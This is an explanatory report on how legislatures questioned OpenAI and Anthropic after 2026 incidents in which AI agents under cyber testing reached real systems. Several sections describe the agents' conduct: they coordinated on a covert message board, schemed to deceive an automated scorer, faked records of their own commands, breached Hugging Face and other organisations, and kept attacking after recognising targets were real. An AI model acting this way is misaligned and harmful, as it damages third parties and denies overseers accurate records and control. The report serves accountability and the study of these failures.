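# Parliamentary oversight of frontier AI developers' security testing and sandbox escapes

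## How frontier models are security-tested and how legislatures ask about it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Before they release a model, they test its ability to carry out cyber operations, such as finding software flaws or breaking into computers. In 2026, several models under test reached real systems belonging to other organisations. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Legislators in the United States, Australia and Britain then tried to find out what had happened. How much they could learn depended on what records such tests leave, who holds them, and what a legislature can do when the holder is reluctant to share them.

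### What the tests involve

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps without step-by-step instruction. A chatbot user reads each answer before typing the next question, but an agent in a cyber test can keep running commands, sometimes for days, choosing each one based on the last result without anyone watching.

A common security test is the capture-the-flag challenge. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes it, the tester gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a secret, the "flag", is on another machine on the network. The model must break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Anthropic began with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added harder benchmarks that require the model to find previously unknown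 weaknesses in software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models with the developers' voluntary cooperation, uses simulated networks known as cyber ranges. In the exercise behind AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made a total of 122 attempts, or runs, across two ranges.

Developers test a model's abilities because these determine what safeguards it needs before release. For the same reason, they switch some safeguards off during testing. A released model usually comes with classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous uses. If the filters stay on and the model fails to break into a system, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter stopped it. AISI therefore disables the developers' classifiers, and Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their tests with fewer safeguards than their public products have.

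"Fewer safeguards" can describe several different arrangements. The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without classifiers and without the usual monitoring for misuse, but they had kept their safety training, the part of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful tasks. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions without this training. A legislator who asks only whether the safeguards were on may therefore get an accurate answer that is of little use. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, and his colleagues asked more specific questions in an August letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked whether its models had the same safety training as the public versions, and what tools, credentials and network access the models had that a public model would not.

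Anthropic itself accepts that removing a model's filters and instructing it to attack something is safe only if the test is properly contained. The test environment, or sandbox, is meant to provide that containment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. They execute the actions the model chooses and limit both the code it can run and its effect on the outside world. A sandbox may have to keep an agent off the open internet, out of the tester's own network and, in most of OpenAI's tests, away from other agents. Any of these separations can fail while the others hold, and testers make exceptions to them. OpenAI let sandboxed models install software through a service on its internal network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and relied on its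 virtual machines to protect the rest of its systems.

Broadly defined, a sandbox escape is any case in which a model under training or test reaches systems outside its test environment, whether it got past a control or somebody set up the environment wrongly. Anthropic's own incidents meet this definition, though the company would object to the term. It attributes them to a human configuration error that left internet access open when the model had been told it had none, and it stresses that no model deliberately tried to get out. AISI's incident falls outside even the broad definition because AISI had permitted internet access, but its investigators catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. A committee that asked only about escapes could therefore receive a complete and honest reply that left out such a case. Casar and his colleagues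 avoided this problem by also asking how often, in the past year, a model had acted outside its "authorized boundary", and they listed examples, including the use of credentials nobody had issued to it.

### Who holds the records, and what they would show

The developer's staff run the models, receive the alerts and decide whether a test continues, so the developer holds most of the information a legislator would want, but seldom all of it. Anthropic's incidents took place in, or in connection with, an environment belonging to Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps to run such tests. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and establishing which company misunderstood the other would require records from both. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, House members asked Anthropic itself why its evaluation partner had failed to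 detect the incidents.

A government institute such as AISI has records of the tests it runs itself, but outside reviewers see only what the developer lets them see. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, examined the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI. Rep. Casar objected in a second letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) that they had had six days of supervised access and could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. In a September letter (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026), Sen. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether the reviewers had had unrestricted access to the logs for the whole episode.

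The affected organisation is the one party whose evidence the developer does not control. Hugging Face said it had reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruding agent (Tech Wire Asia, 2026), and a committee could compare such a reconstruction with the developer's account. This comparison is possible only if the victim noticed something. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected the activity.

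The records themselves fall into roughly six kinds.

| Record | What it contains | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident timeline | Dates and times that someone assembled after the event | In what order did things happen, and how long did the model operate outside? |
| Monitoring logs | Automatic entries for network traffic, logins and alerts | When did the model first reach an outside system, and did an alarm go off? |
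| Agent transcripts | The model's written reasoning, its commands and their results | How did the agent come to choose that target, and did its reasoning mention concealment? |
| Test protocols | The task prompt, scoring rules, tools, permissions and network settings | What had the testers allowed, and what had they told the model? |
| Internal warnings | Staff messages, incident tickets, reports from outsiders | Who saw a problem coming, or saw it first, and whom did they tell? |
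| Decisions to continue or stop | Notes of who decided, when and on what grounds | Did anyone with authority consider halting the test, and why did it resume? |

The timeline is the easiest to obtain but the least independent, because its compiler chooses what to include. Logs and transcripts are created during the run, but some contain the private data of organisations that the model broke into, which is Anthropic's stated reason for withholding most of its transcripts. Transcripts may also be unreliable. Casar wrote in his second letter, summarising the published investigations of the OpenAI case, that agents had faked records of their own tool use and tried to alter transcript logs. A committee with both transcripts and monitoring logs could check one against the other.

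Suppose a model reaches an outside server on day 0. An alert goes off on day 2, and an engineer looks at it and closes it. On day 20 a colleague reading transcripts recognises what happened and writes to her manager. The company tells the server's owner on day 40 and publishes a short account on day 60, which is when a parliamentary committee learns of the incident. The network log would establish the date of the event, but not what anyone at the company knew. To find that out, the committee needs the internal warnings, which are the alert's history (who opened it, what they wrote and when they closed it) and the day 20 message. The company could argue that it "knew" only from day 20, and the committee could argue that the company had the information from day 2. Without those records the committee would have no basis for its argument, because the published account might well begin on day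 20.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says one of its teams had seen instances of disallowed internet access as early as late May, but that the significance of what the agents were doing was not apparent to the leaders who handled the response in July. An alert log would show that the tool worked on 27 June, but explaining why the test continued would require a record of the decision, if one exists. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sought this kind of evidence when he requested OpenAI's internal communications and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions, CyberScoop reported.

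### From a question to a law

A legislature can request information in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if the request is refused. The mildest is a question to a minister. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the British minister for AI. In the letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked, among other things, what reporting requirements apply to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. She requested a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it. A minister answers to parliament and will normally reply, but he can pass on only what the government knows, which may not be much where developers cooperate voluntarily.

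Legislators can write directly to the company, which is the main holder of the records, but it may answer only in part or not at all. Most US legislators can do little more than this on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) explains that individual members may seek voluntary cooperation but cannot open an official committee investigation or issue a subpoena. Legislators with more authority often start with a request too. In a letter of 31 July, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the chairman and senior minority member of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing without invoking any power to compel one.

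The next step is an invitation to a hearing, which requires a committee. In Britain this is usually a select committee, a group of legislators who examine a subject, take evidence and report. Casar and his allies could not call a hearing themselves, so they sent a letter urging the Speaker of the House to arrange one with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). If a witness at a hearing skips a question, the person who asked it can ask again. But a chief executive may truthfully not know who closed an alert on a particular night. The Congressional Research Service counts preparation and documentation before hearings among the things that make oversight effective, which is a reason to ask for the logs first.

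If the invitation fails, a committee may be able to issue a binding order to appear or to produce documents. Americans call this a subpoena, Australians call it a summons when it concerns a witness, and British committees refer to their power to "send for persons, papers and records". Committees tend to hold this power in reserve. For example, a proposed resolution in the Parliament of Australia's *Procedures for dealing with witnesses* would have Australian House committees issue a summons only after deciding that the circumstances warrant one. The British power is also limited to witnesses within the UK, as Hannah White explains in *In contempt*, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

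Legislatures can enforce their orders by punishing people for contempt, the offence of obstructing them. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in testimony that a subpoena with no means of enforcement would be little more than a formal request for information. Penalties range from possible prosecution in the United States to a formal admonishment in Britain. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* recounts the case of Dominic Cummings, the former campaign director of Vote Leave, whom a Commons committee invited to give evidence about "fake news". He declined, ignored the committee's order and then ignored an order of the House itself. The House referred him to its Privileges Committee in June 2018, that committee found him in contempt the following March, and the House admonished him in April. Within four months he was the prime minister's chief adviser.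 A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that refusing in Britain would mostly harm the company's reputation, though that may be enough to deter a company that wants government contracts or lighter regulation.

Legislation is the strongest instrument and usually the slowest. Unlike the other instruments, it can oblige every developer to report incidents that no legislator has heard of and so could not ask about. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) uses a distinction from the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of activity on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups raise complaints, and then responds. The distinction concerns government agencies, but the manual's lessons generally extend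 to private companies. The inquiries of 2026 were responses to alarms, but outsiders could not always raise one. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them. A law requiring incident reports would make the alarm depend less on victims noticing a break-in and on developers choosing to disclose it.

### Legislature and regulator

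None of these instruments lets a committee enter a developer's premises, suspend a test or fine the company for a badly built sandbox. A legislature holds inquiries and makes laws. A regulator applies those laws by inspecting the companies they cover, and it can sanction companies that break them. A regulator's inquiry can end in an order to the company, but a select committee's usually ends in a report. The report's recommendations, as UK Parliament's *Give evidence to a select committee* explains, go mostly to the government, which may reject them.

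AISI tests leading AI systems before and after deployment and uses the findings to help developers strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It is not a regulator. It depends on developers for access, and a company that withdrew its cooperation would break no law. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has regulatory powers over AI models. The Next Web (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI had answered the House members without giving them the logs they had requested, while the Commission had been able since 2 August to require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. Congress would have to pass a law and name an agency to enforce it before anyone in Washington could have that power.

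## The escapes of 2026 and what the developers disclosed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the behaviour that led to the break-in had begun at least two months earlier, and some OpenAI staff had seen it. The most detailed chronology is in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, came out the same day and deals mainly with the week of the attack. It did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so OpenAI is the only source for most of the dates on which the company learned something.

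### Two months of warnings

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which required files on the internet that the agent could not reach. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried and failed to get out through the internal service that sandboxed models use to install software. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in that service asking whether any other agent had a copy. As more agents found the notes and added their own, the service gradually became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

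By 26 May they had exploited one to reach the open internet. That day, agents in an unrelated training run went through a web gateway that OpenAI provided for some tasks, found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online, and used them to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but its agents were already using other people's credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks earlier.

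The next escalation came during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 26 June agents in that test took administrator-level control of the package service, which set off the alert of 27 June. According to the technical report, the on-call staff who let the test continue had traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the service as an improvised message board. Yet the report also says that the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the next incident, on 5 July. Both statements can be true if the on-call staff's findings did not reach those leaders. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response in this period.

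The incident of 5 July was hard to overlook because the agents' traffic had crashed the service the night before. Responders found an unauthorised account and signs of an administrator-level compromise, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. Rebuilding the service also unintentionally erased the message board. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC) agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

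### The attack on Hugging Face

The new round of ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, and others on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never planned to release. Many had tasks that may have been unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

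An agent stuck on one such task started a new board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours. METR counts roughly 1,200 participants by 13 July, who exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. It estimates that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The great majority of the agents in the test therefore never joined the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join when their tasks were harder and when they were allowed more reasoning.

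OpenAI and METR give different accounts of what the agents were after. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR interprets the transcripts as showing that the agents already had a way to produce the answers within hours of the board's creation. They held back because they believed the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached by the intended method. They organised large joint projects to deceive the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these. METR concludes that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts, so the intrusion gained the agents nothing on the test.

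On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems began the next day. In less than 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data and placed some of it in public repositories. Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

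Hugging Face's own technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. It starts earlier because it includes a first stage in which the agents worked through other parties' systems to reach a launching point. Hugging Face drew part of this evidence from logs that the agents had left on one of those systems. The two chronologies are consistent where they overlap.

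METR also found that agents had faked the record of at least one command in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. A committee that obtained transcripts would need to know which set of records it had been given.

### Who noticed, and who spoke first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, that the company did not know which model the system used, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. The company had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it used an open model on its own machines.

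On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data had been affected. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research environment, where agents were now attacking the company's own systems. OpenAI describes these attacks as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but they prompted its response. The break-in alone had not led OpenAI to investigate its agents.

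The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, then contacted Hugging Face. Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

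OpenAI went public the next day, 21 July, with findings it labelled preliminary. Its statement named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and disclosed that the models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out. It did not mention the message board, the number of agents or the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. A week later OpenAI added that the second model was a research prototype never intended for release, and that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They had entered "a few" more in other evaluations. The agents' collaboration became public on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports 37 pages from OpenAI and 91 from METR and Redwood.

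Some of that delay is easy to defend, because nobody could have counted the agents on 21 July, when the investigation was a day or two old. The delay in disclosing the alerts is harder to defend, because OpenAI's security staff had handled both of them and had opened a formal incident over the second. Whoever drafted the July statement may not have known this, but for five weeks its readers could not learn from it that there had been two earlier chances to intervene.

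### Anthropic's review and its revisions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and by 24 July had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the contractor, and the affected organisations, one of which it could not immediately reach. It published its account on 30 July. Anthropic acted quickly once it found the incidents, but the earliest dated from April. Rep. Casar's office later pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

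In one of the three, Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued the attack after recognising that the target was real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

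An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model was the newest of the three, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment that revised this account. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and Anthropic reported no further cases of similar or greater severity. It also reported that Opus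 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post had mentioned access to the data but not the deletion.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between a model's conduct and what its developers intend. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulated. By September it thought it should not have based such strong claims on the models' statements about their own beliefs.

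Anthropic's researchers had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 continued to take offensive actions when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped on its own kept attacking in most of its reruns. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. This explanation is less flattering than the first, and the company published it voluntarily. The revision also gives legislators reason to treat any account written within a week of discovery as provisional.

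### Controls passed and routes left open

In the July break-in at Hugging Face, models got past a control. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but the agents found flaws in the software between them and the network. All four Anthropic incidents were misconfigurations, so the models had no barrier to get past. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts that the company had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the set-up of the environment itself.

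In the test that AISI reported on 4 August, Mythos 5 had internet access because the testers had granted it. OpenAI's agents also used a gateway the company had provided when they wrote to Hugging Face in May. The problem in both cases was what the models did with a connection they were allowed to have, so a more secure sandbox would have helped only by removing that connection.

Anthropic says one evaluation partner built all four tests in which its incidents occurred, and it named Irregular as that partner when it disclosed the first three incidents. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own research environment, and AISI ran its own exercise. A committee investigating Irregular would therefore be examining the Anthropic incidents, and it could ask who was responsible for checking the network connection before each test. For OpenAI, the more useful question is why the tests restarted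 on 7 July, two days after the company found its package service compromised.

All dates below are in 2026. "Unknown" marks a date that has not been established, and each public disclosure listed is the first by any party unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents reach the internet during training | By 26 May | An internal team saw some of it in late May | Unknown | August |
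| OpenAI: agents take over the internal package service | 26 June to 4 July | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July | 6 July, to JFrog about the flaw | By 26 August |
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face: between 13 and 16 July; OpenAI: alert on 19 July, link made on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July |
| OpenAI: accounts on four other services | From 9 July for one account; otherwise unknown | By 28 July | Unknown | 28 July |
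| Anthropic: three organisations | Earliest in April; otherwise unknown | 24 July | 27 July for two; unknown for the third | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | Unknown | September |

Once the two companies understood that they had broken into somebody's systems, they told the victim within days if they could reach it. Most of the delay came before they understood what had happened. Eight days passed between the start of OpenAI's break-in and the alert that led the company to discover it. Anthropic took about three months to recognize its earliest July case and about seven months to recognize the January incident, though the record was in its files. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have done little to shorten these delays.

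### What the companies decided for themselves

Voluntary disclosure revealed much that even some of the victims had missed. Anthropic might not have looked for such cases in July if OpenAI had kept quiet. OpenAI published a chronology accurate to the minute, including entries that reflect badly on its own staff.

Each company also decided where to look. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It left out the transcripts containing the January incident because Anthropic wrongly believed the model had no such access in them. The mistake came to light because an outside reviewer was due to receive the records. OpenAI said in July that agents had entered a few accounts during other evaluations, but it did not give the detail it gave for those connected with Hugging Face.

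The companies also decided whom to name. OpenAI calls one of the affected services "Organization 1" in its report, and Anthropic has not identified the organisations its models broke into. This is defensible, since a victim may not want its weaknesses advertised, but it prevents legislators from asking those organisations whether the developer described the damage accurately. They could ask Hugging Face in the OpenAI case because it had made public statements.

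Disclosure of near misses, meaning containment failures that cause no known harm outside the developer, depends most heavily on the company's goodwill because there is no victim to report them. OpenAI's package-service incident of 5 July was a near miss when it happened. JFrog learned of the flaw because it had to repair its product, but the public learned of the incident only after the attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a reason to explain it. It is impossible to say whether the incident would otherwise have become public. In August, Anthropic reviewed its internal tests and found that models had used configuration errors in several sandboxes, though none had led to an outside compromise.

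Such cases are probably common. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log them systematically and to open the most serious to independent investigation, or at least independent review. OpenAI has since promised a protocol that will define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test. The protocol will also cover telling affected parties when OpenAI considers it "appropriate".

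## Letters from members of the US House of Representatives

On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's first statement, the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to the company asking for more information than it had published. They were Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat. According to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), the two wanted to know how the models had got round OpenAI's safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner. The same day, the consumer group Public Citizen and dozens of other organisations urged Congress in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) to open an investigation immediately.

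Democrats asked the most detailed questions. On 10 August Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Doris Matsui of California wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Press Releases* (2026) gives slightly higher totals, perhaps because others joined later. The members gave both companies until 24 August to reply. They sent no such letter to Meta, although The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* notes that Meta had disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had breached another company's systems.

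### What the members asked

The OpenAI letter has 23 numbered questions and the Anthropic letter 17, many of them in several parts. Most fall under four subjects.

The members' first topic is monitoring during tests. They asked OpenAI whether it had watched the agents as closely as it does in other pre-release testing, and whether models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. Reuters had reported that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests, and the members asked for a description of each case. Their questions to Anthropic focused on its contractor, Irregular (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked whether Anthropic had verified the integrity of Irregular's test environment, and whether it had helped design or review Irregular's logging.

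The members asked each company whether its models had ever disabled or avoided monitoring, and how often in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised limits. They also asked OpenAI when it first learned that its models could get round sandboxes, and whether any model had left notes or code for later models to find.

The members also asked what the companies had changed since the incidents, which rules governed escalation to senior managers, and whether the companies had told any government agency. They wanted the companies to publish the internal logs, the task prompts, the scoring incentives and the models' written reasoning.

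Using only public documents, the members identified the weakest point in Anthropic's July explanation, which was that the models had believed real systems were simulated. The members pointed out that this explanation seemed to rest on what the models had written in their transcripts, and that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often omits the factors actually driving a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the belief in some other way, for instance by rerunning the models under changed conditions. Anthropic published such reruns in September, along with its revised explanation. It is unclear whether the members' question played any part in that.

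### What the companies supplied

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August. On 2 September, Casar told both companies that their responses were insufficient. OpenAI had mostly referred him to existing publications, including its Black Hat talk, its blog post, the review by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had eventually provided some of the logs, but Casar accused the company in his letter of failing to release them.

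The table compares the main requests with what Casar said he had received and what the companies had published. His letters are a critic's account and occasionally oversimplify. For example, he wrote that OpenAI had let its evaluations continue after both the June and July alerts. OpenAI says it took the compromised service offline after the July alert and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
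|---|---|---|
| Public release of the logs | No | No |
| Timeline | Yes, in the technical report of 26 August | In part: the earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months |
| Number of times models acted outside their limits in the past year | No figure; a footnote mentions "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" | No answer |
| Cases of disconnected monitoring | No confirmation or denial | Members did not ask about the reported cases |
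| Earlier warnings of the risk | No mention of the staff warnings that members cited in October | No full answer |
| Task prompts and scoring | Descriptions in published reports, but no originals | No full answer on prompts or reasoning |
| Whether the company had found every unauthorised action | No answer | No full answer; staff found a fourth incident in August |
| Contact with law enforcement or government | The reply names no agency | No full answer on its reporting rules |
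| A guarantee against recurrence | No answer | No answer |

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. No developer could honestly guarantee that an escape will never happen again, so silence on that point reveals little. OpenAI's failure to say how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, is harder to excuse. The members had asked for the capability level, the date, the person responsible and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. OpenAI could have supplied these facts from its files if it had classified the models, or said that it had not.

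The question about completeness mattered most in Anthropic's case. Casar complained on 2 September that the company had not said which models, dates and kinds of test its 141,006 reviewed runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The discovery of the January incident showed that there had been at least one more.

Anthropic's reply contained some new information. According to Rep. Casar's office, the company wrote that Mythos 5 had recognised that releasing its malicious package would be a real attack unless the environment was simulated, and had then convinced itself that the environment was simulated. Casar took this as confirmation that the members had been right to ask for evidence beyond the transcripts. Anthropic also said the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour, but Casar answered that nobody outside the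 company could check this without the logs. OpenAI's report also prompted him to ask whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and whose job it was to look for it.

His main objection to OpenAI's reply concerned the outside review. "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release," he wrote in the letter published by Rep. Casar's office. He added that the reviewers had not seen all the models' output and had themselves said they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Their study period also excluded the agents' message board in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's technical report covers both episodes, so the public had only the company's account of them.

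Casar was right that a review is different from publication, but that does not mean OpenAI should have published everything. Raw logs of a break-in can contain stolen credentials and the private data that Anthropic was unwilling to expose. A developer could avoid much of this risk by giving the records to a congressional committee in confidence. The members had asked for public release, which is easier to refuse, and were not acting through a committee that could receive the records confidentially.

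### The warnings that came out in October

Casar had set a new deadline of 15 September. It is unclear whether either company met it, but when he and 19 other Democrats wrote to OpenAI again on 29 October, they still cited its answer of 31 August. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November.

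Citing the New York Times, the members wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The August letter had asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident, and how it had responded. According to the members, OpenAI's reply did not mention these warnings.

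If the newspaper's account is accurate, the most damaging omission in the correspondence is the August reply's failure to mention that two employees had raised the alarm. Readers can see that the count of past incidents is missing, but they could not have known from the reply that employees had raised the alarm, and the members learned of it from the press.

The October letter also concerned employees who might provide such information. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages with a researcher then at Redwood Research. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The members asked what the three had shared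 and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for speaking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to talk to legislators, who rely heavily on voluntary disclosures from employees when they have no subpoena.

### Why the companies could decline

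Casar and his co-signatories were all Democrats, and Republicans controlled the House. As The Next Web explained in August, members of the minority cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, so Casar could not use these powers even though he sat on the House Oversight Committee. OpenAI missed his first deadline by a week and faced no penalty beyond a critical letter.

Unlike the other requests, the briefing request from Ogles and Ramirez came from a subcommittee chairman of the majority party. In August it was the only formal request to OpenAI with a committee behind it. But OpenAI would have been obliged to comply only if it had refused and then received a subpoena.

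The Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Republican committee chairs decided which hearings took place. Casar and 18 colleagues, with Ramirez as co-leader, wrote to Johnson on 10 August asking for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, when Altman was urging Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring government approval of models. Johnson called the meeting productive and spoke of a "light touch" framework.

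The Next Web also argued that the companies kept the initiative because every fact Congress asked about had first appeared in a blog post by the company responsible. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did, and some of the members' best questions drew on Reuters reporting. But the members had no independent way to find out what had happened inside a developer.

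### Ten members from both parties

In mid-September a bipartisan group sought legislation instead. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a letter from seven Democrats and three Republicans to Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. The Republicans were Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. Only one of the ten, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, had also signed the August letters to the companies.

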